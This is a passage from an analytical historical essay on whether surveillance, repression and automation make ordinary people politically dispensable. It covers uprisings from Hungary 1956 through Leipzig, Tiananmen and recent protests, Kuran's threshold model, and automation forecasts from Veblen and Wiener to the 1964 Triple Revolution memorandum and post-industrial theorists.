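The Hungarian revolution of 1956 brought down a communist government in a few days, and most of the army joined it or stood aside. Soviet tanks then crushed it, killing some 2,500 people. In *Totalitarian Imperialism* (1958), Arendt called it "a true event whose stature will not depend upon victory or defeat". She was struck that the regime had favoured and taught the people who began it, including students and writers, yet its control of every school and newspaper had not made them believers. She concluded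 that such a regime was more likely to collapse suddenly than to become normal gradually.

Arendt added an epilogue on Hungary to the second edition of her book (Berkowitz 2021, *Hannah Arendt and C.L.R. James*) but dropped it from later editions. Eurozine's *The lost treasure of the revolution* suggests that she misjudged the 1956 uprising by making it sound like the first velvet revolution. Her account described 1956 poorly, since many Hungarians had fought with rifles and petrol bombs, but it anticipated the events of 1989 well.

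Hungary also showed why the satellites were a special case, because a local army's refusal to put down a revolt was not enough when a foreign army would do it. The Wilson Center's *Looking Back at the Cold War* describes Moscow's use of force to keep eastern Europe communist as a lasting Soviet principle, and dates its reversal to 1989, under Mikhail Gorbachev.

### Leipzig, 9 October 1989

East Germany had probably the most thorough secret police in history. In 1989 the Stasi had about 91,000 full-time employees and roughly 180,000 unofficial informers in a population of 16.4 million. That is one employee for every 180 inhabitants, or one person in sixty if informers are included. These figures closely fit Sharp's argument that more detailed control takes more helpers. The Stasi had microphones and machines for steaming open letters, but it still needed large numbers of people to use them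 and write up the results.

The Stasi knew a lot about the opposition. In a June 1989 report, it counted about 2,500 activists and a hard core of about sixty. At the end of August the minister in charge, Erich Mielke, asked his regional commanders whether there might be another 17 June, meaning the workers' uprising that Soviet tanks had put down in 1953. A colonel assured him that there would not be, because it was their job to prevent it.

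In the summer of 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, and tens of thousands of East Germans left through it. Others began to demonstrate in Leipzig on Mondays after prayers for peace at St Nicholas Church. Friedrich and Brzezinski had named churches among the "islands of separateness" where people could keep some distance from the regime, though they thought of them more as refuges than as places to start a revolution.

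By Monday 9 October 1989, many people in Leipzig expected a massacre. East German leaders had publicly approved of the killings in Beijing four months earlier. Police had beaten and arrested demonstrators over the weekend, and a local newspaper had printed a letter in which a militia commander promised to stop the counter-revolution, with weapons if necessary. The state assembled about 8,000 police, soldiers and factory militiamen, but at least 70,000 people marched.

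Several people held back. Kurt Masur, the conductor of the city's orchestra, had written an appeal for calm that afternoon with a theologian, a cabaret performer and three local party officials, and loudspeakers broadcast it in the centre. Some militiamen had not reported for duty. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting party chief in the district, phoned Berlin for instructions, and Egon Krenz, the Politburo member in charge of security, said he would call back. The approaching crowd was far too large to disperse without shooting, so Hackenberg told the police to act only in self-defence. Krenz called back with his approval after most of the marchers had gone past. Soviet troops stayed in their barracks.

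Nobody ordered the security forces to fire, so nobody knows how many would have refused. The chain of command above them failed because no official wanted to be responsible for the order. A week later about 120,000 people marched. Krenz and others removed the party leader, Erich Honecker, on 18 October, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November. Voters replaced the communists in March 1990.

### Kuran's model of hidden preferences

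How could the Stasi be right about the number of activists and so wrong about the danger? The economist Timur Kuran offered an answer in *Now Out of Never* (1991). People under a dictatorship hide what they think, which he called preference falsification, and whether they stop hiding it depends on how many others already have. Silence has a cost, because it is unpleasant to live a lie, but protest is dangerous, and the danger falls as the crowd grows. Each person $i$ therefore has a threshold $T_i$, the share of the population that must be protesting before he or she will join. If $S$ is the share protesting now, person $i$ protests when

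$$S \ge T_i$$

Kuran illustrated this with imaginary societies of ten people, whose thresholds are percentages.

| Society | Thresholds | Protesters in the end |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 1 |
| B | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 9 |
| C | 0, 10, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 2 |

In society A, one person protests whatever anyone else does, so $S$ is 10 per cent. Nobody else will join at that level, so the protest stays at one person. In society B, the second person is slightly braver or angrier and joins at 10 per cent. That raises $S$ to 20 per cent, which brings in the third person, and so on until everyone but the last person is protesting. Society C has the same second person, but the third waits for 30 per cent, so the protest stops at two people.

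The three societies are almost equally unhappy, and a secret policeman counting protesters would see one person in both A and B until B erupted. To tell A and B apart, he would have to know everybody's threshold for joining a protest. People hide their thresholds from him, especially if they fear him, and may not know them themselves. After the East German revolution, the Allensbach institute, a West German polling organisation, asked East Germans whether they had expected it a year before. About three-quarters said it had taken them completely by surprise.

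Kuran accepted that the model can explain almost any revolution or quiet year after the fact, because nobody can observe thresholds in advance. Another weakness is that the danger of protesting depends only on the number of protesters in the model, when it depends at least as much on orders to the police. The thresholds themselves must have fallen in Leipzig on the evening of 9 October, when 70,000 people marched and went home unhurt. But the model does help explain what was wrong with the 1956 theory. Friedrich and Brzezinski took outward conformity as a sign that control was working, but it also hid from the rulers how weak their support was.

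### Tiananmen and North Korea

China's leaders survived a larger movement in the same year. Students began to occupy Tiananmen Square in Beijing in April 1989, and workers joined them. When the government declared martial law on 20 May, crowds surrounded the army's trucks and talked to the soldiers, and the troops withdrew to the outskirts. Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his men into the city and later went to prison for it.

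Up to this point, the army fitted Chorley's description of a crippled one. But Deng Xiaoping and the party elders were willing to give the order in their own names, and they had other generals. They brought in well over 100,000 troops, many of whom came from distant provinces and had no ties to Beijing. On the night of 3 June these soldiers forced their way to Tiananmen Square with rifle fire and armoured vehicles. The government admitted to about 200 civilian deaths, and other estimates run from several hundred to several thousand.

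China's weapons were no more advanced than East Germany's, and its police watched citizens much less closely than the Stasi did. The difference was that China's leaders ordered the use of force and found people to carry it out. Many governments have learned from this to keep several separate armed forces, so that one general's refusal isn't enough to prevent a crackdown.

North Korea is the strongest evidence for the totalitarian model. The Kim family has ruled since 1948. The state solders radio dials to its own stations, grades families by their supposed loyalty, and puts every household into a neighbourhood unit whose head reports on its members. A United Nations inquiry estimated in 2014 that between 80,000 and 120,000 people were in political prison camps. In the 1990s a famine killed perhaps 600,000 to a million people, and no popular revolt is known to have followed. In Kuran's terms,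 punishing a protester's parents and children raises thresholds so high that nearly everyone would join a protest only if almost everyone else already had.

North Koreans apparently cannot overthrow their dictatorship, but they are not politically dispensable in the sense of being unneeded. The country keeps more than a million people in uniform out of about 26 million, and sends students, soldiers and office workers to plant rice by hand. The government relies on its people more than most governments do and gives them less in return. As with slavery, being needed has not given them political power. The technology is also primitive, and most of the control comes from neighbours informing on each other, files kept on citizens, and collective punishment.

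### Fewer uprisings now succeed

Mass protest was very successful in the two decades after 1989. Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist at Harvard, has compiled data on campaigns since 1900 that tried to remove a national leader or win independence. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that 65 per cent of the nonviolent ones succeeded in the 1990s, and that the rate had stayed above 40 per cent from the 1960s until about 2010. Since 2010 it has been under 34 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for violent campaigns.

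Chenoweth attributes much of the decline to the campaigns themselves. In the 1990s the average campaign drew 2.7 per cent of the population at its peak, but after 2010 it drew 1.3 per cent. Social media let campaigns gather a crowd quickly without building the organisation needed to hold out or negotiate, and recent movements have relied more on marches than on strikes. Governments have also become better at waiting protests out and dividing them. The remaining dictatorships may be tougher, because the weaker ones fell in the 1980s and 1990s. The number of campaigns also reached a record in the 2010s, so more of them may have started with poor prospects.

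Of these developments, digital repression, meaning censorship, online surveillance and internet shutdowns, would matter most to Friedrich and Brzezinski. In a 2013 study, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts collected posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese websites before censors could delete them, then checked which ones disappeared. Harsh criticism of the government often survived. The censors removed posts about events that might bring people into the streets, whether for or against the government. A dictator following Kuran's model would do roughly the same, letting people complain as long as they could not see how many others would join them.

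Erica Frantz, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Joseph Wright found that dictatorships that survived between 2000 and 2017 had used more digital repression on average than those that collapsed. This is weak evidence by itself, because richer and better-organised governments can do more of it and might have lasted anyway. The researchers also found that governments that increased digital repression tended to increase torture and killing as well. Software has therefore not replaced the people who carry out the violence, and if anything it helps them choose their victims.

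Xu Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) comes closest to confirming the old fear. Chinese counties adopted a police surveillance system at different times, so Xu could compare changes in counties that had it with changes in those that did not yet. After adopting it, counties arrested more political activists, spent more on public security, and provided fewer public goods. Xu argues that a government that can't identify its enemies has to keep everyone fairly content, while one that can identify them can arrest a few and spend less on the rest. Selectorate theory predicts a shift in the same direction. In this case, better information seems to have made ordinary people's goodwill less valuable to officials, though officials still needed their work and taxes.

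### Recent uprisings

Digital controls have also backfired. On 4 September 2025 Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms, and four days later young people, already angry about corruption, filled the streets of Kathmandu. Reuters reported that 19 people died that day, most of them when police opened fire. The next day crowds burned the parliament building and the prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, resigned. The army took over the streets, and after talks with the army and protesters, the president appointed a former chief justice to lead the country to elections. Over seventy people died in all. Oli was an elected prime minister in a fragile coalition, so his fall is weak evidence about dictatorships, but it shows how much attention a ban can draw to the people it is meant to silence.

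Bangladesh is a better test, because Sheikh Hasina had jailed opponents and held elections that the main opposition boycotted. In July 2024 her government shut down the internet, and the United Nations later estimated that as many as 1,400 people died in the repression. Reuters reported that the army chief met his generals on the night of 4 August and decided that troops would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew. Hasina fled to India the next day.

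Shopkeepers in Tehran closed their shops on 28 December 2025 after Iran's currency fell to a record low, and protests soon spread to every province. On 8 January 2026 the government cut off the internet. Over that night and the next, security forces killed people on a scale that Iran had not seen in earlier protests, and the crowds were gone within days. The authorities acknowledged 3,117 deaths. The Associated Press reported a count of about 7,000 by HRANA, a US-based activists' news agency, and other estimates were much higher.

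The Shah's government fell in February 1979, on the day his army declared itself neutral. The Islamic Republic built the Revolutionary Guards partly to prevent a repeat. They have their own bases, businesses and volunteer militia, and their commanders would lose a great deal if the system fell. Iran's blackout helped hide the killing and keep protesters from coordinating, but Bangladesh had a blackout too. The clearest difference is that Iran's forces kept shooting, while the Bangladeshi army refused to shoot.

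### The score

The totalitarian model wrongly predicted what rulers would need. East Germany needed more and more people to administer its control, and none of the technology on the 1956 list removed the need for soldiers and officials to obey.

Friedrich and Brzezinski deserve some credit for the exceptions they made. East Germany, Poland and Hungary were satellites whose governments fell once Moscow would no longer send tanks. The Soviet Union is the fairer test, and the prediction's record there is mixed. No crowd stormed the Kremlin, but strikes, nationalist movements in the republics, the failed coup of 1991 and Gorbachev's own reforms brought down the state in about six years, without a foreign invasion.

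Kirkpatrick was right about most of her specific comparisons. She thought Brazil, Argentina and Chile were more likely to democratise than Cuba, Taiwan more likely than China, and South Korea more likely than North Korea. The five countries she favoured in these comparisons were all democracies by the late 1990s. She also thought Zaire was more likely to democratise than Angola, but it did not become a democracy. Her general claim about communist regimes proved wrong ten years after she made it.

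Chorley's narrower claim has held up best, because what armed men did or were told to do decided the outcome in Leipzig, Beijing, Dhaka and Tehran. The trend since 2010 favours dictators, and Xu's findings on counties suggest that this may be partly because governments now have to buy less consent. It is still too early to say the prediction was partly right, since uprisings continue to succeed and smaller, less organised campaigns might explain most of the trend. Chenoweth advises movements to rely less on marches and more on strikes, but strikes only work while employers need the strikers, and other writers had been predicting since 1919 that machines would end that need too.

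## Engineers, automation and the jobless majority, 1919–1970

In 1919 the American economist Thorstein Veblen argued that a strike by engineers would harm modern industry more than a strike by anyone else. In essays he collected as *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921), he described industry as one interlocking machine that only trained technicians understood. He thought its owners contributed little but sabotage, by which he meant holding back output to keep prices up. He believed the technicians could throw the owners out by stopping work, and that such a strike would need only "a minute fraction of one per cent" of the population.

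Veblen wrote that the engineers would need the support of workers in transport, mining and other basic industries, so he did not consider everyone else superfluous. He also did not expect engineers to take control of industry soon, because they were comfortable employees. But later writers kept his idea that only a few experts could run production, and Burnham's ruling managers derive from it.

### Technocracy

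Howard Scott, who had known Veblen in New York and called himself an engineer, took the idea much further. In 1932 he ran a small research group at Columbia University that charted how much energy and labour American industries used. Almost a quarter of American workers were unemployed, and newspapers seized on his claim that machines had permanently eliminated their jobs. Scott reportedly expected 20 million unemployed within eighteen months.

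His movement, Technocracy, wanted to abolish prices and money and give each citizen an equal share of the continent's output as energy certificates. Under a 1934 plan, citizens would work about sixteen hours a week between the ages of 25 and 45. Engineers would run every industry and fill vacancies from their own ranks, and there would be no elections. This is the purest version of the idea that ordinary people could become politically dispensable, because they would still have had an income but no say in how they were governed.

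The technocracy movement collapsed quickly. Engineers and economists found many errors in its figures, Howard Scott gave a rambling speech on national radio in January 1933, and Columbia cut its ties with him within days. Unemployment peaked that year at about 13 million people. By 1944 the unemployment rate had fallen to 1.2 per cent because of the wartime demand for soldiers and workers.

The workers Scott had written off also soon became much harder to ignore. James Boggs (1963), a Black autoworker who had moved from Alabama to Detroit, described how members of the new industrial unions shut down production in the late 1930s until management gave way, and forced it to hire thousands of people it did not want. He added that the unions never solved unemployment, even at their strongest, and that only the war did.

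### Machines that could make judgments

Technocracy was a theory about energy, since the machines its proponents counted replaced muscle. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had worked on automatic aiming for anti-aircraft guns, thought the next machines would replace judgment. Wiener (1949) wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Auto Workers, on 13 August, having already tried several times to contact the labour movement. According to Portside, a company had asked Wiener to help it automate its work, and he was alarmed. He told Reuther that computers joined to production machinery would lead to a "factory without employees", and that under the existing industrial set-up the resulting unemployment "can only be disastrous". He guessed that the situation would become critical in ten to twenty years, or sooner if there was a war.

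In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener expected "an abrupt and final cessation" of demand for purely repetitive factory labour. He compared the automatic machine to a slave and argued that anyone who competes with slave labour must accept its conditions.

Wiener's prediction was due to come true between 1959 and 1969. Over the twenty years to 1969, American factory employment rose from about 13 million to more than 18 million, and unemployment ended the period at 3.5 per cent. Bailey concludes in *Were the Luddites right?* that the mass unemployment Wiener predicted did not occur. Part of the reason is that much of what managers called automation was fairly ordinary. The word came into use through a department that Ford set up in 1947, and RealClearBooks' *The Automation Myth* (2022) notes that the plans of the executive behind it relied mainly on nineteenth-century techniques for speeding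 up the line. Many autoworkers complained of layoffs and overwork at the same time, as one would expect if the line were running faster rather than without workers.

Michael Young, a British sociologist who had written the Labour Party's 1945 manifesto, gave the idea its most political form in his satire *The Rise of the Meritocracy* (1958). Its narrator looks back from 2034 on a Britain that has sorted its children by intelligence. About a third of adults can no longer do any job the economy needs, so the state makes them domestic servants to the clever. They also have nobody to lead them, because the schools find and promote the able working-class children who would once have been stuck in their class and run its unions and party. The narrator is therefore confident that a populist revolt will fail, but a publisher's footnote records his death in the next riot. Young was warning against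 selection more than against machines, but he saw that a large group of people can lose the ability to organise even if it stays large.

### Michael's cybernation

The American social psychologist Donald Michael coined the word "cybernation" for production run by computers joined to self-regulating machines. In *Cybernation* (1962), he predicted a small society of people who understood the computers. According to Marginal Revolution's *Donald N. Michael on our future cybernation* (2014), he expected some of the others to keep jobs that depend on dealing with people in person. The rest would work short hours on tasks the government invented for them and live on public money, and the country might send some of them to poorer places where automation was less advanced. People who understood the computers would probably have to begin training in childhood, as intensively as a ballerina.

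A reviewer wrote in Dissent's *Cybernation* that the argument over a 25-hour week for electricians was already irrelevant, because the question would soon be whether industrial workers had any hours at all. Mattick (1962), a Marxist who took Michael seriously, observed that the work force had grown even though machines had continuously displaced workers. Michael's case therefore depended on automation being different in kind from earlier machinery, a conclusion he had reached by extending the trends of the previous ten years over the next twenty.

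Those twenty years ended in 1982. Unemployment averaged 9.7 per cent that year, the highest since before the war, mainly because of the Federal Reserve's high interest rates. Even so, the number of Americans with jobs had grown by half since 1962.

### The Triple Revolution memorandum

On 22 March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of 26 people, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. The group included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal, the socialist writer Michael Harrington, the student leaders Tom Hayden and Todd Gitlin, and Boggs. The three revolutions were in cybernation, nuclear weapons and human rights, and the committee wrote mostly about the first.

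The committee argued that most families live on wages, so people get the right to consume mainly through jobs. If machines can produce almost without limit and need little human help, output grows while fewer people earn the money to buy it. Those without wages fall back on relief and buy very little, so factories run below capacity and lay off more people, whose spending falls in turn. The committee called this link between income and jobs the main brake on production, and thought only military and space spending, about a tenth of the economy, was hiding how bad things were.

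The committee offered several kinds of evidence.

- Output per hour had grown by more than 3.5 per cent a year from 1961 to 1963, faster than the historical average. A durable machine might cost as little as a third of the yearly wage of the worker it replaced.
- Official unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5 per cent throughout the decade, and stood at about 15 per cent for teenagers and 30 per cent for Black teenagers. Counting people who had given up looking, the committee put the number who wanted work at over eight million, twice the official figure.
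- Of 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962, more than half were in the public sector, mostly in teaching. Private industry had created only about 200,000 "through its own efforts".

The last of these is the most striking and the weakest. A boom peaked in 1957, and the next five years included two recessions, so almost any count of private jobs over that period would look poor. The committee still concluded that the private sector would not create a significant number of jobs in the coming years.

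The committee's central calculation can be reconstructed. If hours do not change, unemployment stays level when

$$g_Y = g_P + g_L$$

where $g_Y$ is the growth of output, $g_P$ the growth of output per worker and $g_L$ the growth of the labour force. Productivity growth of 3.5 per cent and a labour force growing by about 1.5 per cent mean that output must grow by 5 per cent. In an economy of roughly $600 billion that is $30 billion a year, which is the figure the committee gave. Reducing unemployment to an acceptable level would take another $40–60 billion. Nothing in the equation makes growth of 5 per cent impossible. The forecast depended on the claim that cybernation would push $g_P$ up while the shortage of wages held $g_Y$ down.

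The committee proposed an adequate income for every individual and family as a right, whether or not they worked. For the transition it also wanted 100,000 more teachers trained each year, up to a million cheap homes a year, at least $2 billion a year spent on public works, and democratic planning bodies to guide the changes. It wanted unions to organise the unemployed, so that "these voiceless people" would have some say. Boggs and the economist Robert Theobald objected in a footnote that these transitional measures belonged to the old economy of scarcity.

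The memorandum forecast economic exclusion, so people who cite it as a prophecy of political dispensability misread it slightly. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution feared that an "efficient and dehumanized community" might emerge by default, but it thought machines made democracy easier, because releasing people from dull labour "frees them to become citizens". In its covering letter, the committee also warned of "unprecedented economic and social disorder" if the government did nothing, and people able to cause that much disorder would still have political leverage.

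### Boggs, Willhelm and the people nobody needed

Boggs argued that displaced farmhands had been able to go to the cities, but displaced factory workers had nowhere to go. In *The Challenge of Automation*, Boggs (1963) called them "expendables" whom capitalism could not employ at a profit, yet "can't just kill them off", so it would have to feed them. He predicted that people with jobs would come to resent paying for people without them, that some would propose letting the unemployed starve, and that the country would divide over it. He thought Marxists had never faced the possibility that capitalism might not need a mass of workers.

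Boggs (1966) argued in *The Negro and Cybernation* that Black Americans had always taken the jobs that white workers left behind, and that cybernation was removing those jobs. They would still be at the bottom, but now outside industry. He did not think this would make them powerless. An employer can discipline a worker but has much less hold over someone who is only a consumer, so the jobless would be freer to use political power. Black graduates were also going into teaching and public service, where he expected the important decisions about sharing wealth to be made.

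In a 1964 article, Sidney Willhelm, a sociologist at Buffalo, and Elwin Powell argued that Black Americans were moving from oppression into uselessness. The journalist Nat Hentoff quoted their view that the Black worker was "merely a weathervane for the future" of many whites. Hentoff himself went further and raised the possibility of a welfare society in which technology kept the masses contented and they had no part in any decision.

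Willhelm's book *Who Needs the Negro?* (1970) argued that the need for Black labour had always limited racism, and that automation removed this limit. He pointed to American Indians, whose land white settlers had wanted but whose labour they mostly had not. He feared that Black Americans would eventually be exterminated, and returned to this fear in *The Economic Demise of Blacks in America: A Prelude to Genocide?* (1986).

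Critics called Willhelm's argument paranoid. Rubenstein (1984), a scholar of religion who wrote about the Holocaust, replied in *Technology, Unemployment and Genocide* that Willhelm was describing what might happen in a period of extreme scarcity, so prosperous times could not test his claim. Rubenstein held that modern economies create "surplus" people whom governments then try to remove by emigration, expulsion, war or murder. He even suggested that the generals of the First World War half understood that industry no longer needed their soldiers.

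That suggestion is very hard to accept, since every government in that war was desperately short of men for its armies and factories. The Holocaust is also awkward for the theory, because Germany murdered millions of Jews, many of them skilled workers, during a severe labour shortage. Rubenstein concedes that a government may target people whose work it could use. Being needed therefore does not protect a hated minority, and Willhelm relied too heavily on the argument from need.

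### The economists' reply

Most economists blamed the unemployment behind the alarm on a shortage of spending. Commentary's *Automation and the State* complained that the president's Council of Economic Advisers expected more investment and consumer demand to do more than anything else for displaced workers. Congress had already acted on this theory by cutting income taxes in February 1964. The main dissent came from Charles Killingsworth of Michigan State University, who argued that technology had shifted demand towards educated workers, so extra spending would produce shortages of engineers long before it created jobs for labourers without diplomas. A reviewer for The New York Review of Books thought the two best parts of a book of studies on automation were an article by Killingsworth and a conversation in which Willard Wirtz, the secretary of labour, described how Congress resisted even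 studying the labour market, let alone planning for it.

The computer scientist and economist Herbert Simon replied differently. He believed that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years, a bolder claim than any in the memorandum, but he still expected full employment. People would move into the work where machines had the smallest relative advantage, such as jobs on rough ground that need flexible use of the hands and eyes. His argument shows that people would have work, but not that it would pay enough to live on.

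Johnson's staff answered the committee on 6 April 1964 with a polite letter mentioning that he had asked Congress for a commission on technological change. The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress reported in February 1966. Its fourteen members included Reuther, the head of IBM, the economist Robert Solow and the sociologist Daniel Bell. Their best-known conclusion was that technology eliminates jobs, not work. They found that productivity growth had risen from about 2 or 2.5 per cent a year before the war to a little over 3 per cent after it. They considered this increase substantial but not revolutionary, and saw no sign that growth was about to jump.

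The commission explained persistent unemployment by comparing the labor market to a queue. Employers hire from the front, where the educated and experienced stand, and total spending in the economy determines how far down the line they get. Technology affects who stands at the back, but whether those workers find jobs depends on economic growth. This explanation reconciles much of Killingsworth's argument with the Council's.

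The commission rejected the committee's diagnosis but recommended fairly similar policies. It wanted the government to act as employer of last resort, starting with about 500,000 public jobs, and it asked Congress to consider a minimum income. Three union members, including Reuther, complained that the report lacked urgency. Michael conceded little in his reply to a sceptical review by Bell, writing that public programmes on the scale Bell himself wanted would probably need cybernation to run efficiently.

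### What happened after 1964

New data contradicted the committee almost at once. Theobald's (1968) reworked version of its figures, in *Cybernation and Human Rights*, includes a note that unemployment had recently fallen to 5.1 per cent.

| United States | 1964 | 1969 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 5.2% | 3.5% |
| Unemployment, non-white workers | 9.6% | 6.4% |
| Labour force participation | 58.7% | 60.1% |
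| Men's participation | 81.0% | 79.8% |
| Women's participation | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| People in poverty | 19.0% | 12.1% |

Output grew by about 6 per cent a year from 1964 to 1966, above the 5 per cent that the committee thought was getting harder to reach. Private employers, who were said to have stopped creating jobs, added more than nine million in five years. Unemployment among labourers outside farming fell from about 11 per cent to under 7, which was evidence against Killingsworth's twist. Productivity growth slowed after 1966 and roughly halved after 1973, by which time cybernation was supposed to be in full effect.

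The Vietnam War helped, because it kept up the military spending that the committee had expected to fall, and the armed forces grew by about 800,000. But civilian employment grew by more than eight million, so the war cannot account for most of the change. In 1973, after American troops had left Vietnam, unemployment was still under 5 per cent.

The dates rule out the possibility that the memorandum failed because it frightened the government into adopting its main policies. Johnson had declared his war on poverty in January 1964 and signed the tax cut in February, and the White House letter of April listed steps already taken. The idea of a guaranteed income lasted longer. In 1969 President Nixon proposed a minimum income for families with children, and the House of Representatives passed it in 1970, but the Senate did not.

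### Votes for people whom planters no longer needed

The committee, Boggs and Willhelm all thought Black Americans would suffer first. They were right about job losses in the rural South. Machines picked less than a tenth of American cotton in 1950 and nearly all of it by 1970, and hundreds of thousands of Black farm families lost their livelihoods. If the government had listened only to people it needed, it would have listened to these families less and less.

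Instead, Black farm workers got the vote. After police attacked marchers in Selma, Alabama, Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in August 1965. The share of eligible Black citizens registered to vote in Mississippi rose from under 7 per cent before the act to about 60 per cent in 1967. According to History News Network, planters who had worried about how to make Black people work for them had to decide what to do with workers they did not need "and who could now vote". The same account quotes a Black worker who left school after second grade because "they needed me for the farm". The planters' need for his labour had kept him out of school and, like nearly all his neighbours, from voting. This fits the objection from slavery, since coercion was less useful to the planters once they needed less labour.

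Economists Lee Alston and Joseph Ferrie make a related argument about Congress in *Southern Paternalism and the American Welfare State* (1999). Southern landowners had kept workers loyal by giving them credit, housing and protection, and southern congressmen had blocked federal welfare that would have competed with these benefits. When machines replaced the workers, landowners lost interest in keeping them dependent, and the congressmen's resistance weakened. That change was one condition for the Great Society, Johnson's programme of social legislation, which by the end of 1965 had brought in food stamps, Medicare for the old, Medicaid for the poor and federal money for poor schools.

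Black southerners gained other kinds of leverage to replace their labour. About six million moved to other regions between 1916 and 1970, according to Lazonick and colleagues, and in northern cities they could vote for presidents and congressmen. The civil rights movement could fill streets and jails. After the riots in Los Angeles in 1965 and Detroit in 1967, officials also had to consider the risk of disorder. The sociologists Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued in *Regulating the Poor* (1971) that governments expand relief to calm unrest and cut it back when they want people to take low-paid work. Other scholars dispute how much riots contributed to the expansion of relief.

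Southern farm workers still suffered when their labor was no longer needed. In 1962 a Mississippi plantation owner who could do without Fannie Lou Hamer's labor evicted her from her home because she had tried to register to vote. In the winter of 1962–63, Leflore County, Mississippi, stopped handing out federal surplus food while activists were registering voters there. Many families left the state before they could use the vote. The forecast was partly right about southern farm workers. The need for them collapsed, but their formal political power grew, though thousands had to leave home to use it.

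### Black factory workers and men without degrees

Willhelm was wrong about the factories for about a decade. Black workers moved into car, steel and electrical plants in large numbers in the 1960s, and in May 1968 about 4,000 workers walked out of Chrysler's Dodge Main plant near Detroit over the speed of the line. Black militants there then formed their own organisation and stopped production again. Political decisions also raised wages. Ellora Derenoncourt and Claire Montialoux found in 2021 that the extension of the minimum wage in 1967 to farms, restaurants, hospitals and other employers explains over a fifth of the narrowing of the racial earnings gap in those years. They detected no large loss of jobs.

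Between 1967 and 1987 Philadelphia lost 64 per cent of its manufacturing jobs, Chicago 60 per cent, New York 58 per cent and Detroit 51 per cent, according to the sociologist William Julius Wilson's *When Work Disappears* (1996). Black workers had been hired last, and many had the least seniority. Machines were only part of the cause. Companies also moved plants to the suburbs, the South and abroad, and lost sales to Japanese and German rivals. A laid-off man in Detroit still ended up in a position close to the one Boggs had described.

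It was worst for those with little schooling. Becky Pettit and Bruce Western (2004) estimated that, of Black men born between 1965 and 1969 who had not finished high school, nearly 60 per cent had been to prison by their early thirties. Most states bar some people with convictions from voting, at least while they are in prison. Demand for this group's labour fell and many of its members lost political rights, which gives Willhelm's prediction limited support. Crime rates and harsher sentencing laws also contributed a great deal, so automation was only part of the cause. The extermination he feared has not happened in any recession since 1970, and Black unemployment reached a record low of 4.8 per cent in April 2023.

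Among men in general, the slow change the committee noticed was real, but it took much longer than expected. In 1964, according to a 2016 report by President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, 97 per cent of men aged 25 to 54 with no more than a high-school education were working or looking for work, compared with 98 per cent of those with degrees. By 2015 the figures were 83 and 94 per cent. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2022) attribute 50 to 70 per cent of the change in the American wage structure from 1980 to 2016 to the automation of tasks that particular groups of workers had specialised in. Their estimate comes from a model, and other economists give more weight to trade, weaker unions and the supply of graduates, but it makes Killingsworth's twist look more plausible over the long run than it did in 1969.

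The permanently jobless class that the memorandum predicted turned out to be a minority of men, and it emerged over fifty years rather than ten. Meanwhile, so many women took paid work that total labor force participation rose until 2000. Employers came to need these men less and paid them less, but the men kept their votes, and politicians of both parties have competed hard for them. Daniel Bell, who had sat on the commission that dismissed the prospect of mass unemployment, thought industrial workers would lose political influence even if no one was out of work.

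## Post-industrial forecasts that the working class would lose its political power

Between the 1960s and 1980, Bell and several other writers argued that industrial workers would no longer be the main force for political change. The writers disagreed about the cause, though people often merge their arguments. Some thought workers had become too comfortable to rebel, and others thought there would soon be too few of them, so each forecast needs to be tested separately.

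### Too comfortable or too few

In *One-Dimensional Man*, the German-American philosopher Herbert Marcuse (1964) wrote that when a worker and his boss enjoy the same television programme and visit the same resorts, classes have not disappeared, but workers have come to want the comforts that keep the system going. He called this a totalitarianism without terror. He also thought that as machines took over production, the opposition would lose political power along with its share of the work, and that white-collar recruits to the unions would be unlikely to turn radical.

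Marcuse's views on automation were not entirely consistent. He thought that if unions held it back, American industry might fall behind the Soviet Union and slide into a long depression that would revive class conflict. He also thought that complete automation would free people from having to work. In the near future, though, he expected business to avoid class conflict by accepting a bigger welfare state and perhaps even some nationalisation. His forecast would come true if workers could still stop production but no longer used that ability to demand a different kind of society.

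The French sociologist Alain Touraine expected plenty of conflict in post-industrial society. According to a 1972 review of his book *The Post-Industrial Society* in The New York Review of Books, he thought education and knowledge now defined the ruling class more than property did, and that its opponents were the people it allowed to take part in society only on its terms. He drew on the French revolt of May 1968, in which he found technicians, researchers and students more radical than miners or dockers. The new movements, he wrote, "always talk about power rather than about salaries". He still thought no strong movement could do without workers. His forecast would be borne out if the main political fight moved to the control of knowledge and educated but powerless people led the revolt.

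Bell also put knowledge at the centre of his forecast, but he expected much less conflict. In *The Coming of Post-Industrial Society* (1973) he predicted that services would employ most people, that professional and technical workers would become the leading class, and that disputes between labour and employers would no longer be important enough to polarise everything else. He suggested that by 2000 factory workers might make up about 4 per cent of the labour force, the same share as farmers when he wrote. But in a letter to The New York Review of Books he pointed out that industrial society had existed under Hitler, Stalin and American democracy, and said that the politics of post-industrial countries would vary just as much.

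Bell argued that professionals would gain power partly because the economy could not run without them. Max Weber had already objected to that kind of argument early in the twentieth century, pointing out that slave economies depended on slaves, who did not hold power.

In a lecture published in 1978 as *The Forward March of Labour Halted?*, the British Marxist historian Eric Hobsbawm argued that manual workers had fallen from about three-quarters of Britain's population in 1911 to just over half, and that sectional disputes were dividing those who remained. He later said he had not intended the lecture as a current intervention, "still less as a political forecast" (Hobsbawm and Rutherford, in *The forward march*). He had wanted to warn that successful strikes in one trade might only antagonise the public. Callinicos, a Marxist critic, noted in the 1980s that readers frequently confused the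 lecture's thesis with other claims. If the lecture is read as a forecast, its prediction is that the labour movement will not resume its growth.

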